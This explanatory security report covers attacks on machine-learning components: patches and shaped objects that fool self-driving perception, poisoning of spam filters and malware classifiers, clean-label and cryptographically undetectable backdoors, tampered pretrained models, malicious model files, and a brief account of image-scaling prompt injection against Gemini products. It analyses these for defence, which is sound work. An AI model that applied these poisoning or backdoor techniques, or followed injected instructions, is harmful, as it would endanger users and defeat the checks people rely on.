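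A road patch can keep causing the error because it stays in view as the car drives over it. But once the car moves to one side, the camera sees the patch from a new position, and a pattern designed for the original path may stop working. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's motion while designing the patch. After each fooled frame, they calculated where the car would go and what its camera would see from there, then adjusted the pattern so it would keep working. In a simple model of a car whose steering keeps turning at a constant rate, the sideways drift grows roughly with the cube of time, so an attack that lasts twice as long moves the car about eight times as far sideways.

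The researchers tested the attack on 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real driving. It moved the car out of its lane in over 97.5% of them and took about 0.9 seconds on average. Drivers take about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so even an attentive driver would probably have been too late. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time.

The team also used a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials with its automatic emergency braking switched on. However, they fed a recorded attack into the car's software, so the trials show what the car does once the lane detector is wrong, but not whether a printed patch would fool a moving car's camera on a road.

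### Two sensors and one traffic cone

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A car with both sensors can compare their readings, and stickers that confuse the camera hardly affect the lidar. If the camera and the lidar each miss an obstacle 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. Engineers therefore often treat sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors, as a defence against attacks.

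An attacker who finds a change that affects both sensors can break the assumption of independence. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, did this by changing an object's shape, which alters both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. They adjusted the surface of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until the combined system no longer detected it. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken.

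The attack worked more than 91% of the time across three types of object and two fusion systems, with 100 real driving scenes for each object. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The researchers also tested 3D-printed versions of their objects. A lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up the printed object evaded both sensors at 85% to 90% of the positions tested.

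The attacker in this study knew exactly how the car combined its sensors. An object designed to fool one fusion system also fooled another about 75% of the time, so keeping the design secret would help only a little. But the collisions happened only in simulation, and nobody drove a full-sized car at the cone. A radar or ultrasonic sensor with its own emergency brake might prevent some of these collisions, though Cao and colleagues cite a study in which such brakes failed to avoid 60% of crashes.

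Khan and colleagues found that only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed had attacked sensor fusion. They also argue that fusion gives attackers a new target, the rules that reconcile sensors when they disagree. Microsoft also found flaws in logic that combines several outputs when it tested deployed systems. Khan and colleagues' own demonstration, which combined infrared light with false lidar signals to create phantom objects, was entirely simulated.

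Sharing data between vehicles creates a similar dependence. Some experimental cars receive each other's sensor data to see round corners. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that alters this data to move vehicles slightly on the victim's map. Moving a vehicle from the next lane into the victim's path caused needless braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads, and slowed the car by 52% within a second. Moving a real obstacle out of the path delayed braking in only 4 of 10 cases. The samples are small but, like the formulas for traffic signs, they suggest that false objects are easier to create than real ones are to hide. The researchers' defence flagged all 22 runs, including those in which the attack failed.

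### What recent tests add

Newer studies confirm that brief errors tend to fade before they change what the whole system does. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) put adversarial patterns on simulated pedestrians to make a self-driving car stop for no reason. A single pedestrian did not stop the car in any of ten runs, because the pattern influenced the car too briefly to affect its slow decisions. Two pedestrians standing still also failed. When the two moved in coordination, the false signal lasted longer, and the car came to a full stop in up to half the runs.

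The car's alternatives to the attacker's preferred action also matter. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) models a car as moving between states such as lane keeping, passing, slowing down and stopped. At each step, the attacker has some chance of forcing the next move, and otherwise the car behaves normally. The attacker's best move depends on everything that comes after it.

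Suppose an attacker wants the car to stop. They can fake an obstacle in one lane with 90% success, but when this works, the car stops only 20% of the time and otherwise drives around it. Faking a blockage across the whole road works only 50% of the time, but the car then stops 90% of the time. The single obstacle therefore stops the car in 18% of attempts and the full blockage in 45%, even though the blockage fools the detector less often. Choi and colleagues have so far worked only with simplified examples, so their model explains why component-level results can mislead but doesn't measure how often they do.

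*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several end-to-end planners, in which one large model turns camera images into a planned path. These systems have no separate tracker or hand-written planner, so there may be fewer places for an error to be filtered out. Changing the pixels of each image separately led to collisions in 38.4% of cases, but a single printed-style patch, which had to work in every frame, caused them in only 13.6%. So even without the usual stages, the attack was much less effective when it had to be physically possible. The paper also shows that a careless measure of success can mislead, since on one recorded drive a patch with a random texture counted as a 100% successful attack on one planner without changing the collision rate.

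Defences have the same measurement problem. An open-loop test replays recorded driving, so the car's choices don't affect what it sees next, whereas in a closed-loop test they do. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared several sets of artificial dangerous scenes for training planners. One set gave a planner called DiffusionDrive its lowest collision rate in open-loop adversarial tests, but in closed-loop tests the planner crashed 38.8% of the time after this training, compared with 37.5% before. A different set reduced the closed-loop crash rate to 19.2%.

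Even a count of crashes can miss an attack's effect. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) sent false messages to simulated vehicles that exchange data by radio, and traced each message to the vehicle's response. When the researchers combined several kinds of attack, there were as many collisions as with no attack, but they linked seven of the collisions to false messages. Average safety would look unchanged, but those seven would still refute the strict form of the claim if the attacker couldn't have caused them as easily before.

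### When a system absorbs errors

Designers who rely on the rest of the system to catch a component's mistakes can check how long a mistake must last before the system acts on it. A tracker that drops an object only after many consecutive missed detections protects against attacks that work only occasionally. Memory also protects against attacks that hide objects, but it makes a single false detection more damaging. Requiring several detections before memorising a sign would make false signs harder to create, but the system would take longer to notice real ones.

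Independent sensors help as long as the attacker can't affect them all with one object or one false message. The number of sensors matters less than which inputs they share. A camera and a lidar that sense the same altered cone can fail together, as can every car that relies on the same false data.

Errors grow when a component's output changes its own later inputs, as in steering, or when the system acts on one output without checking it against anything else. The attacker's preparation can matter just as much. With no change to the car, the same system of detector, tracker and planner stopped at every sign under the older attacks but ran most of the signs after the attacks were redesigned. Gentler braking alone also made one of the older attacks work. A team that reuses a detector in another vehicle, or retunes the brakes on the same one, therefore needs to repeat the system-level tests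 even if the detector hasn't changed.

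## Can a component be corrupted through its training?

Attackers can corrupt a component if they can influence its training data or supply part of the model. Security products are especially exposed because attackers write much of the data they learn from. A spam filter has to learn from spam, and a malware classifier learns from files that anyone can upload, including malware authors. Poisoning a component takes more initial work than evading it, but one successful attack can make it mishandle many later inputs.

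### From an uploaded file to a changed model

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe how training data usually reaches a malware classifier:

1. Someone uploads a file to a platform that collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies.
2. The platform runs a pool of antivirus engines on the file and labels it according to their verdicts.
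3. A security company acquires the labelled files, and may add a smaller set that its own staff have checked.
4. The company retrains its classifier on the combined data and sends the new version to customers.
5. The new version may treat files that resemble the uploaded one differently.

The attacker controls only the first step, but can repeat it as often as the platform allows. Companies accept this because they need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and harmless software is too varied for them to collect themselves. Screening that many files is also very difficult.

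Email filters have a similar loop. If an organisation retrains its filter every week on the mail it receives, an attacker can try to corrupt each new version just by sending mail.

The second step doesn't prevent all poisoning attacks, even though an attacker can't choose the label. The attacks on spam filters and malware classifiers described below work even when every poisoned example has the correct label.

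### Making a spam filter useless

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They sent it emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The emails were correctly labelled as spam in the filter's training data, so the filter learned that ordinary words were signs of spam.

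SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 5,000 of each kind, and "scaffolding" appears in ten legitimate messages and one spam message, which gives it a score of 1/11, or 0.09. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 102 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.91. A word that appeared in 100 legitimate messages and ten spam messages would also start at 0.09 but rise only to 0.52. The attack therefore works best on rarer words, for which the filter has little other evidence.

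Nelson and colleagues added attack emails to a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, for the SpamBayes filter. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. At that rate, most people would gain nothing from using the filter, and if they turned it off, the spammer's other messages would reach them.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each email contained a list of 90,000 words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 such emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At that rate, 101 emails would contain about three times as many, so the attacker would have written roughly three-quarters of the training text. A limit on message length would make the attack much harder, although the attacker could use shorter lists of well-chosen words.

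The team also found a defence that worked well in a small trial. It trains the filter on a few messages with and without each new email, and discards the email if it makes the filter noticeably worse at recognising legitimate mail. This caught every dictionary email and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. A second defence, which adjusted the filter's thresholds after each retraining, was less useful. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter classified almost all spam as unsure.

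### Choosing one message to block

An attacker may prefer to cause a single error that nobody notices. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the rival's name and products. When the filter retrains, those words become signs of spam.

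The team tried this on 20 legitimate emails, adding 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. If the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification 60% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The defence that caught the dictionary emails failed here because these messages affected an email that had not arrived yet and did little harm to the filtering of mail already in the training set.

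This refutes the strict form of the claim for a service that previously had only a fixed list of blocked senders. Adding the filter gives the contractor a way to block a rival's message that didn't exist before. It does so even if the filter is only an extra check. (Attackers can also poison a learned database index, mainly to slow it down.)

In a targeted miss, by contrast, the attacker wants the component to let a chosen harmful item through. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a related real incident, though it doesn't demonstrate a targeted miss. Around 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had taken a sample, used the tool metame to generate many variants of its code, and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Several security vendors began classifying the variants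 as that ransomware, even though most of them didn't run.

The incident shows that an outsider can put a large number of manufactured files into a shared feed and affect how companies label them. It doesn't show that any working malware got past a product as a result. If the labels were wrong, they were false positives, since vendors flagged files that couldn't do any harm. MITRE ATLAS classifies the case as poisoning of the vendors' training data, but lists the actor as unknown and gives no references or measurements. AVID's entry on the incident is a copy of the ATLAS account, so it isn't independent evidence.

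The uploads were also easy to recognise on inspection, because all the files had the same compile time and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Grouping near-identical files and counting each group once before training would have greatly reduced the uploads' influence, but a more careful attacker would vary the files more.

### A backdoor made from harmless programs

Severi and colleagues tested a backdoor that would let many malicious files past a malware classifier. The attacker adds a pattern to harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label them as harmless, and the classifier learns from these examples to associate the pattern with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same pattern to malware. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because all the labels are correct.

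The team used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,351 features. To choose a pattern, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushes a model's score towards "malicious" or "harmless". They compared two strategies:

- The **strong** strategy picks the most influential features and sets them to values that tell the model little about whether a file is malicious. There is then little existing evidence for the poisoned files to overcome.
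- The **stealthy** strategy picks the feature that points most clearly towards harmless software and a common value for it. It then discards every program without that value and repeats the process on the rest. The resulting pattern already occurs naturally in hundreds or thousands of real programs.

The strong attack was very effective when the team could change any feature. They poisoned 6,000 of the 600,000 training files, or 1%, with a pattern of eight features. A classifier built from 100 decision trees then recognised fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the pattern. When trained without the poison, it had recognised all of them. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1%, so routine testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor. A neural network was harder to poison and needed a pattern of at least 32 features for a comparable effect.

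Attackers have less freedom to change real programs. Most EMBER features are counts scrambled by a hash function, so an attacker can't easily set them to chosen values. Others depend on each other or affect whether the program runs. Severi and colleagues found only 17 that they could reliably change. With these, the strong attack at 1% poisoning left the decision-tree model recognising 56% of the malware that carried the pattern, and the stealthy attack left it recognising 83%. The 56% is a large improvement for the defender over the under 3% recognised without this limit, though the paper describes the limited attack as slightly less effective. Doubling the amount of poison made up most of the difference.

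The changes also broke some of the malware. Of the malicious programs to which the pattern could be added, between 61% and 66% still worked in a test environment. All the harmless programs kept their correct label. The team estimated that an attacker could use up to 47% of the malware and 75% of the harmless programs in a typical feed. That is enough for an attacker who can discard the programs that fail, and an attacker who writes their own programs could fit them to the pattern from the start.

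Similar attacks worked on other file types. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a PDF classifier recognised only 21% of malicious files containing the pattern. With 2% poisoned, an Android classifier recognised 43%.

### Cleaning the training data

A company that suspects poisoning can try to remove the poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues had the most success with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags files that take unusually few splits to separate from the rest. The table shows the results when the attacker could change only the 17 practical features. The strong attack on the neural network used a variation on the strategy above that chose the rarest feature values.

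| Model | Attack | Malware with the pattern caught before cleaning | Poisoned files found, out of 6,000 | Harmless files also removed | Malware with the pattern caught after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Strong | 56% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99% |
| Decision trees | Stealthy | 83% | 204 | 8,927 | 84% |
| Neural network | Strong | 41% | 6,000 | 14,512 | over 99% |
| Neural network | Stealthy | 85% | 175 | 13,289 | 80% |

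Cleaning completely stopped the strong attacks, but it also removed a few per cent of the harmless training files. It found almost none of the stealthy poisoned files, because they looked like ordinary software. But the stealthy attacks were much weaker, and the classifiers still caught more than four-fifths of the malware. An attacker therefore has to choose between an effective pattern and one that survives cleaning. A stealthy attack is still useful to a criminal with many malware files, since about one in six would get through.

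The good results also depended on the team knowing which features to check. They ran the algorithm on the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier. When they gave it all the features, it found only about 1% of the poison. Another method, which looks for a statistical signature that poisoned files share, raised detection of the stealthy attack on the neural network from 85% to 97%, but it also removed 45,000 harmless files. A clustering method removed between 93,000 and 138,000 harmless files, up to nearly half of those in the training set.

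*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, divides more recent defences into methods that remove suspicious examples, methods that repair them and methods that change the training so that any remaining poison has less effect. One system from 2024 splits the dataset and then uses adversarial training to try to produce a model that has no backdoor and resists evasion. These results come from image classifiers, where a trigger is often a visible patch, so they don't show how well the same methods would find a pattern of file features that real programs share.

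*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoors. However, it supports this with papers from 2021 and 2022, so it is weak evidence about the newest defences. Researchers are still studying the conflict between strength and stealth that Severi's team measured in 2020. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (October 2026) examines how the values an attacker chooses for a pattern affect both its strength and the chance that cleaning will detect it. The paper also lists defences that compare the predictions of several models, because models trained on different data may disagree about a poisoned file.

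### How much poison, and for how long?

An attacker needs about 100 emails to control 1% of a 10,000-message mailbox, but a million poisoned programs to control 1% of a company's 100-million-program training set. Those programs would also all have to share a pattern without the company grouping them together. Neither Nelson's team nor Severi's established whether the necessary share stays the same as the dataset grows. If it does, a component that learns from one person's or one small organisation's data is much easier to poison than one with a very large dataset.

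Attackers also need to know which features the classifier uses to carry out Severi's attack, but they don't need the model itself. In the hardest case the team tried, the attacker could change only the 17 practical features, had a fifth of the training data and built the pattern using a substitute model. The classifier's detection of malware with the pattern then fell by about 11% with 1% of the data poisoned, and by about 40% with 4% poisoned, which is 24,000 files at EMBER's size.

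These experiments trained each model on poisoned data and then tested it, so they don't show how long the effects would last in a product. If a company trains only on recent data, the poison will eventually drop out and the attacker will have to send more. A backdoor may also become less useful once the attacker uses it. Other tools or victims would identify some of the malware, those files would enter the feed with the label "malicious", and the next round of training would weaken the link between the pattern and harmless software. This could take weeks, and a short criminal campaign might be over by then.

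The experiments also measured the classifier alone. A product that runs a program in a test environment before allowing it might stop malware that the poisoned classifier missed.

An older system may already be vulnerable to poisoning before a trained model replaces it. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Autograph, a system that automatically wrote rules to block network worms. The attacker first behaved suspiciously so that Autograph would analyze their traffic, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate use. Autograph then wrote rules that blocked legitimate users. If human analysts wrote all the rules in the older system, an attacker would have had to deceive them instead, which is usually slower and harder to do in bulk.

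### Parts that someone else has trained

A team can protect its own training data and still receive a corrupted model. Developers often download a feature extractor, a model that turns an image or text into a list of useful numbers, and attach their own classifier to it. *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017) examined 27,123 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016 and found that 13.8% used at least one of seven popular feature extractors.

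The team then altered a feature extractor so that a skin-cancer system would call one chosen malignant lesion benign. This is a targeted miss, although the attacker changes the model directly and doesn't touch the training data. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Attach a substitute classifier to the extractor, since the attacker doesn't know which classifier the developer will use.
2. Find parameters that strongly affect the result for the chosen image but have small values, which suggests that they matter little for other images.
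3. Change those parameters slightly in the direction that makes the image look benign.

At the best setting, the attack succeeded in essentially all of 156 trials, each targeting a different image. It changed the system's diagnosis for about 3% of other images. A developer could easily overlook this, because training the same network twice also gives slightly different results. The attack still worked after the developer retrained the whole system, although the paper gives success rates of both 80% and 100% for this case. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of the model's parameters that changed, with 3.3% in the abstract and about 0.03% in the detailed results.

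The attack is less practical than its success rate suggests. The attacker must have the exact image in advance and persuade the developer to use the altered extractor. The trials did not test whether a second photograph of the same lesion would also fool the system. A hospital could reject an altered copy of a reputable publisher's component by checking its digital signature, but the check would not help if the publisher were dishonest. Zhang and colleagues point out that converting a model to a different number format also changes its parameters, so publishers may need to sign a separate version for each format.

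Small components may be harder to corrupt in this way. The team also attacked a system that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from their medical history, and varied how many numbers the extractor produced. For one type of classifier predicting heart rhythm problems, going from 50 numbers to 200 raised the attack's success rate from 61% to 73%, while the share of other patients affected fell from 1.0% to 0.6%. A larger component probably gives the attacker more room to change one result without disturbing others. Even with 50 numbers, though, the attack succeeded more often than not.

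An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it. MITRE ATLAS describes how researchers extracted models from Android apps and inserted a small network that recognises a visual trigger. When the trigger appears, the altered model ignores its usual result and gives the attacker's. The researchers identified 54 vulnerable apps, including some for recognising banknotes and checking faces. But the attacker still has to get the altered app onto the victim's phone, and someone who can do that could usually change the app's ordinary code as well. The model adds more risk when developers inspect code carefully but accept model files without question. (Some model files can also run an attacker's code as soon as a program loads them.)

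### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, a buyer with any realistic amount of computation cannot rule out a backdoor in a supplied model by testing it. In their setting, the attacker is the company that trains the model, not an outsider who contributes data.

Their first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes the buyer can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, someone without the key can't find any input on which the original and altered models differ. This assumption is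 reasonable, since banks and software companies rely on similar ones. A buyer who can read the model's inner workings might still notice the signature check.

The second result holds even if the buyer has all the parameters and the training data, but covers only certain simple designs. One of them, random Fourier features, calculates many features of the form

cos(g·x + b),

where x is the input and the trainer draws each list of numbers g at random. A linear model then uses these features, and the sign of its score decides the class. A dishonest trainer picks a secret change s and draws every g so that g·s is close to an odd multiple of π. Adding s to any input then reverses the sign of nearly every feature, because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ. The score changes sign too, so the model gives the opposite answer.

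The numbers in g look like ordinary random ones to anyone who doesn't know s. Telling them apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, because an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, not with the data or the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one layer of random features, under a different assumption. These models are small and old-fashioned, so a simple design doesn't guarantee that a buyer can detect a backdoor by inspecting the model.

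The proofs don't apply to an attacker who can only upload files or send email, because such an attacker doesn't control the random numbers or the model's design. They also don't show that deployed models contain such backdoors. And a buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For the random Fourier design, a buyer who has trustworthy data and can afford the training could do this by training a new model with random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. This is realistic for many narrow components, since a small model can take only hours or days to train.

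## Can the model file and the code around it be attacked?

A model file can compromise a system before the model makes any predictions, because some file formats run code when loaded. The programs that prepare a model's inputs also contain ordinary bugs, which an attacker may be able to exploit without knowing anything about machine learning.

### What arrives with the model

Suppose an email service adds a small model that looks for copied brand logos in attached images. The model may be only a few megabytes of numbers, and it can't open a JPEG by itself. The service has to add or reuse several other parts:

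| Part | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Decodes the attachment into pixels | A malformed file crashes the service, corrupts its memory or decodes into the wrong picture |
| Preprocessing | Shrinks the picture and rescales its values | The model receives a different picture from the one a person sees, or an invalid number |
| Runtime library | Carries out the model's calculations | Lost precision or an invalid number changes the result |
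| Model file | Stores the parameters and sometimes the model's design | Loading the file runs an attacker's code |
| Update channel | Delivers new versions of the model | An attacker substitutes another model |

Anyone who can send an email can reach the first three parts through an attachment. To reach the last two, an attacker usually has to break into a supplier's account or persuade a developer to download a file.

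How much of this is new depends on the baseline system. If the service already makes thumbnails of attached images, it already decodes JPEGs, and the logo model can share that parser. A service that never opened images before has to add an image library, and a flaw in that library could give an attacker control of the mail server. Gmail's file-type model reads raw bytes, so it needs no parser for the formats it recognises.

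### Ordinary bugs that change a model's answer

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for such flaws in OpenCV, a computer vision library, and Malheur, a program that groups malware samples by their behaviour. They also inspected the source code of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for simpler models. Of the seven bugs they found, OpenCV contained three and Malheur contained two. Another was in scikit-learn, and the last was in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack compressed files. The team exploited all but one of the seven.

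Some of these bugs were conventional security flaws. An attacker could use a corrupted archive to exploit the libarchive bug and run code on the machine that opened it, and two of the OpenCV bugs let an image corrupt the program's memory. Others silently changed the model's answer.

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records the crashes. The team adapted it to find bugs that cause wrong answers without a crash, by changing OpenCV's face detection program to crash whenever it found no face. They started the fuzzer from a portrait, and after 10.1 million variations it produced a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV decoded incorrectly, so the detector missed the face. The method worked in all five trials. The attack doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so adversarial training would not have stopped it.

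One bug in Malheur let a corrupted archive overwrite the table of features in the program's memory, including the features of files that other people had submitted. Ordinary evasion does not let attackers do this. The team demonstrated the attack with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attacker would probably have needed a second flaw to get around that protection.

Screening the inputs helped with crashes but not with evasion. A simple check that tried to open each image with a different image library let through only seven of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV. The images that hid a face passed the same check because they were valid JPEGs.

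Invalid numbers are another possible route of attack, although Stevens and colleagues describe this as a mechanism, not as a bug they found. Numerical libraries often represent the result of an undefined calculation, such as 0/0, as NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, and NaN is never greater than, less than, or equal to any number.

Suppose an intrusion detector calculates average packet size by dividing bytes by packets, and an attacker opens a connection for which both counts are zero. The average is NaN, so the linear score w·x + b is also NaN, regardless of the other features. Code that flags connections scoring above 0 will let this one through, but code that allows only connections scoring 0 or below will block it. The two rules give the same result for ordinary numbers, so a programmer could easily choose the unsafe one without noticing.

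An invalid number can do more damage during training. Many training methods repeatedly update the weights by

w ← w − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the loss and η sets the size of the step. In a linear model, one example with a score of NaN can make every entry of g NaN, and after the update every weight is NaN. The model is then useless, although the attacker contributed only one example and did not need to choose it carefully. Stevens and colleagues describe a different failure, in which invalid numbers keep the training program from ever reaching its stopping condition. A check that every feature is a finite number prevents both, and it takes only a line or two of code.

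The scikit-learn bug was subtler. Very large numbers lost precision when the library converted them to another type, which drastically changed the coefficients of a linear regression, one of the simplest models in use.

Three of the seven bugs received CVE numbers, all because they let an attacker run code or crash a program. The bugs that only made a model give wrong answers received none, and maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing. The results are old (the developers of libarchive and Malheur fixed their bugs in 2016), so they show what kinds of flaw to look for but are little evidence of how common those flaws are now. Like the Cylance bypass, the study also suggests that CVE records undercount flaws that only affect predictions.

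### When shrinking an image changes it

Image models usually accept only one image size, so the preprocessing code shrinks larger images. Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can make an image that looks harmless at full size but turns into a different picture when shrunk.

The simplest way to shrink a 1,000 × 1,000 image to 100 × 100 is to keep one pixel from each 10 × 10 block. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can change only those, which make up 1% of the image. A person looking at the full-size image may notice a few faint specks, while the model receives whatever picture the attacker chose. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but nothing about the model.

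Averaging all 100 pixels in each block makes the attack much harder. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so changing one pixel moves the average by at most 2.55. To replace the picture, the attacker would have to alter so much of the original that people would probably notice. Common methods that blend only a few neighbouring pixels are easier to attack.

In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used the same principle against several Google products built on Gemini, a large language model. When the products shrank an image, written instructions appeared in it, and the model followed them. A classifier that only recognises logos can't follow instructions, but an attacker could use the same method to give it a landscape while the recipient sees a bank's logo.

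### Why some model files run code

Python programs often save models with pickle, a built-in tool that can store almost any object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and that loading the file executes them. Some instructions import a Python function and call it. This lets pickle restore complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker call a function that runs commands on the computer, with the permissions of the program that loaded the file.

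Safer formats limit what a model file can make the loading program do. SafeTensors, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, so the program that loads them must already contain the model's design. ONNX also stores the design, described using a limited set of mathematical operations. A third approach is to keep pickle but restrict the loader. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a "weights-only" setting that blocks calls to any function outside a short approved list.

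Restrictions can also block legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. One such model, a small one that finds names in English text, has more than a million downloads. The library that loads it turns the restriction off, so its users have to trust the file or inspect it themselves.

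### Safe settings that were not safe

PyTorch's documentation described the weights-only setting as safe. In April 2025, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, recorded that a malicious file could still run code even with this setting on. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a second flaw in the same loader that let a file corrupt memory.

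Such flaws also affect programs that depend on the library. The developers of vLLM, which runs language models, had tried to fix an earlier flaw by switching on the weights-only setting. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* notes that the problem remained until PyTorch fixed its loader.

Keras, another popular library, stores a model's design as JSON, a text format for data. Loading this text can be dangerous, as with pickle, because it names functions for Keras to call. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an attacker could edit it to name any Python function, even when the developer had turned on "safe mode". The first fix allowed only functions from Keras's own packages. OSV's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) reports that one of those functions downloads files, so an attacker could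 use it to overwrite files on the victim's computer.

More ways around safe mode followed. Corgea's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* describes how a model file could itself turn safe mode off. According to OSV's entry on CVE-2025-9905, Keras also ignored safe mode, without warning, when loading an older file format. The person who reported that flaw had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes another flaw, which let a model file load a second, unchecked model.

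| Flaw | Affected versions | What failed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch before 2.6.0 | The restricted loader could run an attacker's code | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | PyTorch before 2.10.0 | A file could corrupt memory in the restricted loader | 2.10.0 |
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | A file could name any Python function | 3.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-8747 | Keras 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | A file could misuse Keras's own functions | 3.11.0 |
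| CVE-2025-9906 | Keras before 3.11.0 | A file could turn safe mode off | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | Safe mode ignored an older format | 3.11.3 |
| CVE-2026-1462 | Keras 3.13.0 | A file could load a second, unchecked model | A change after 3.13.0 |

Severity scores for these flaws need careful interpretation. GitLab scores CVE-2025-1550 at 9.8 out of 10, whereas Google's score in NIST's *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* (2025) is 7.3. The two use different versions of the scoring system. GitLab's score also assumes the attack needs no action from the victim, which fits a service that automatically loads models from strangers. Google's assumes someone has to open the file, which is more realistic for a developer choosing a model to download.

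*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws that let attackers run code through tools presented as secure. It concludes that a file format can't guarantee safety, because the code that interprets the file also matters. These flaws are a good reason to distrust the word "safe" in a setting's name, but not to go back to pickle, because an attacker can run code through an unrestricted pickle loader without finding a flaw.

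Attackers can also get around a safe file format through the channel that delivers model updates. Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickle models to SafeTensors and proposed the new versions to the models' owners. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate this service with a malicious PyTorch model, which would have let an attacker offer altered models under a trusted name.

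### How common are malicious model files?

Attackers have uploaded malicious models to public sites, but estimates of how many vary widely. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, monitored a copy of Hugging Face for three months at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Among more than 705,000 models, they found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format, and 15 used a Keras feature that can hold Python code. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them, and others were harmless demonstrations by researchers.

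Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports a much larger number, 51,700 models that the company's scanner had flagged as unsafe or suspicious across 1.41 million repositories by April 2025. If each flagged model came from a different repository, that would be about one repository in 27. However, a flag isn't proof of an attack. JFrog, which makes its own scanner, examined the models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe on Hugging Face and found that more than 96% were false alarms. Many used a common Python function that is usually harmless but can be dangerous.

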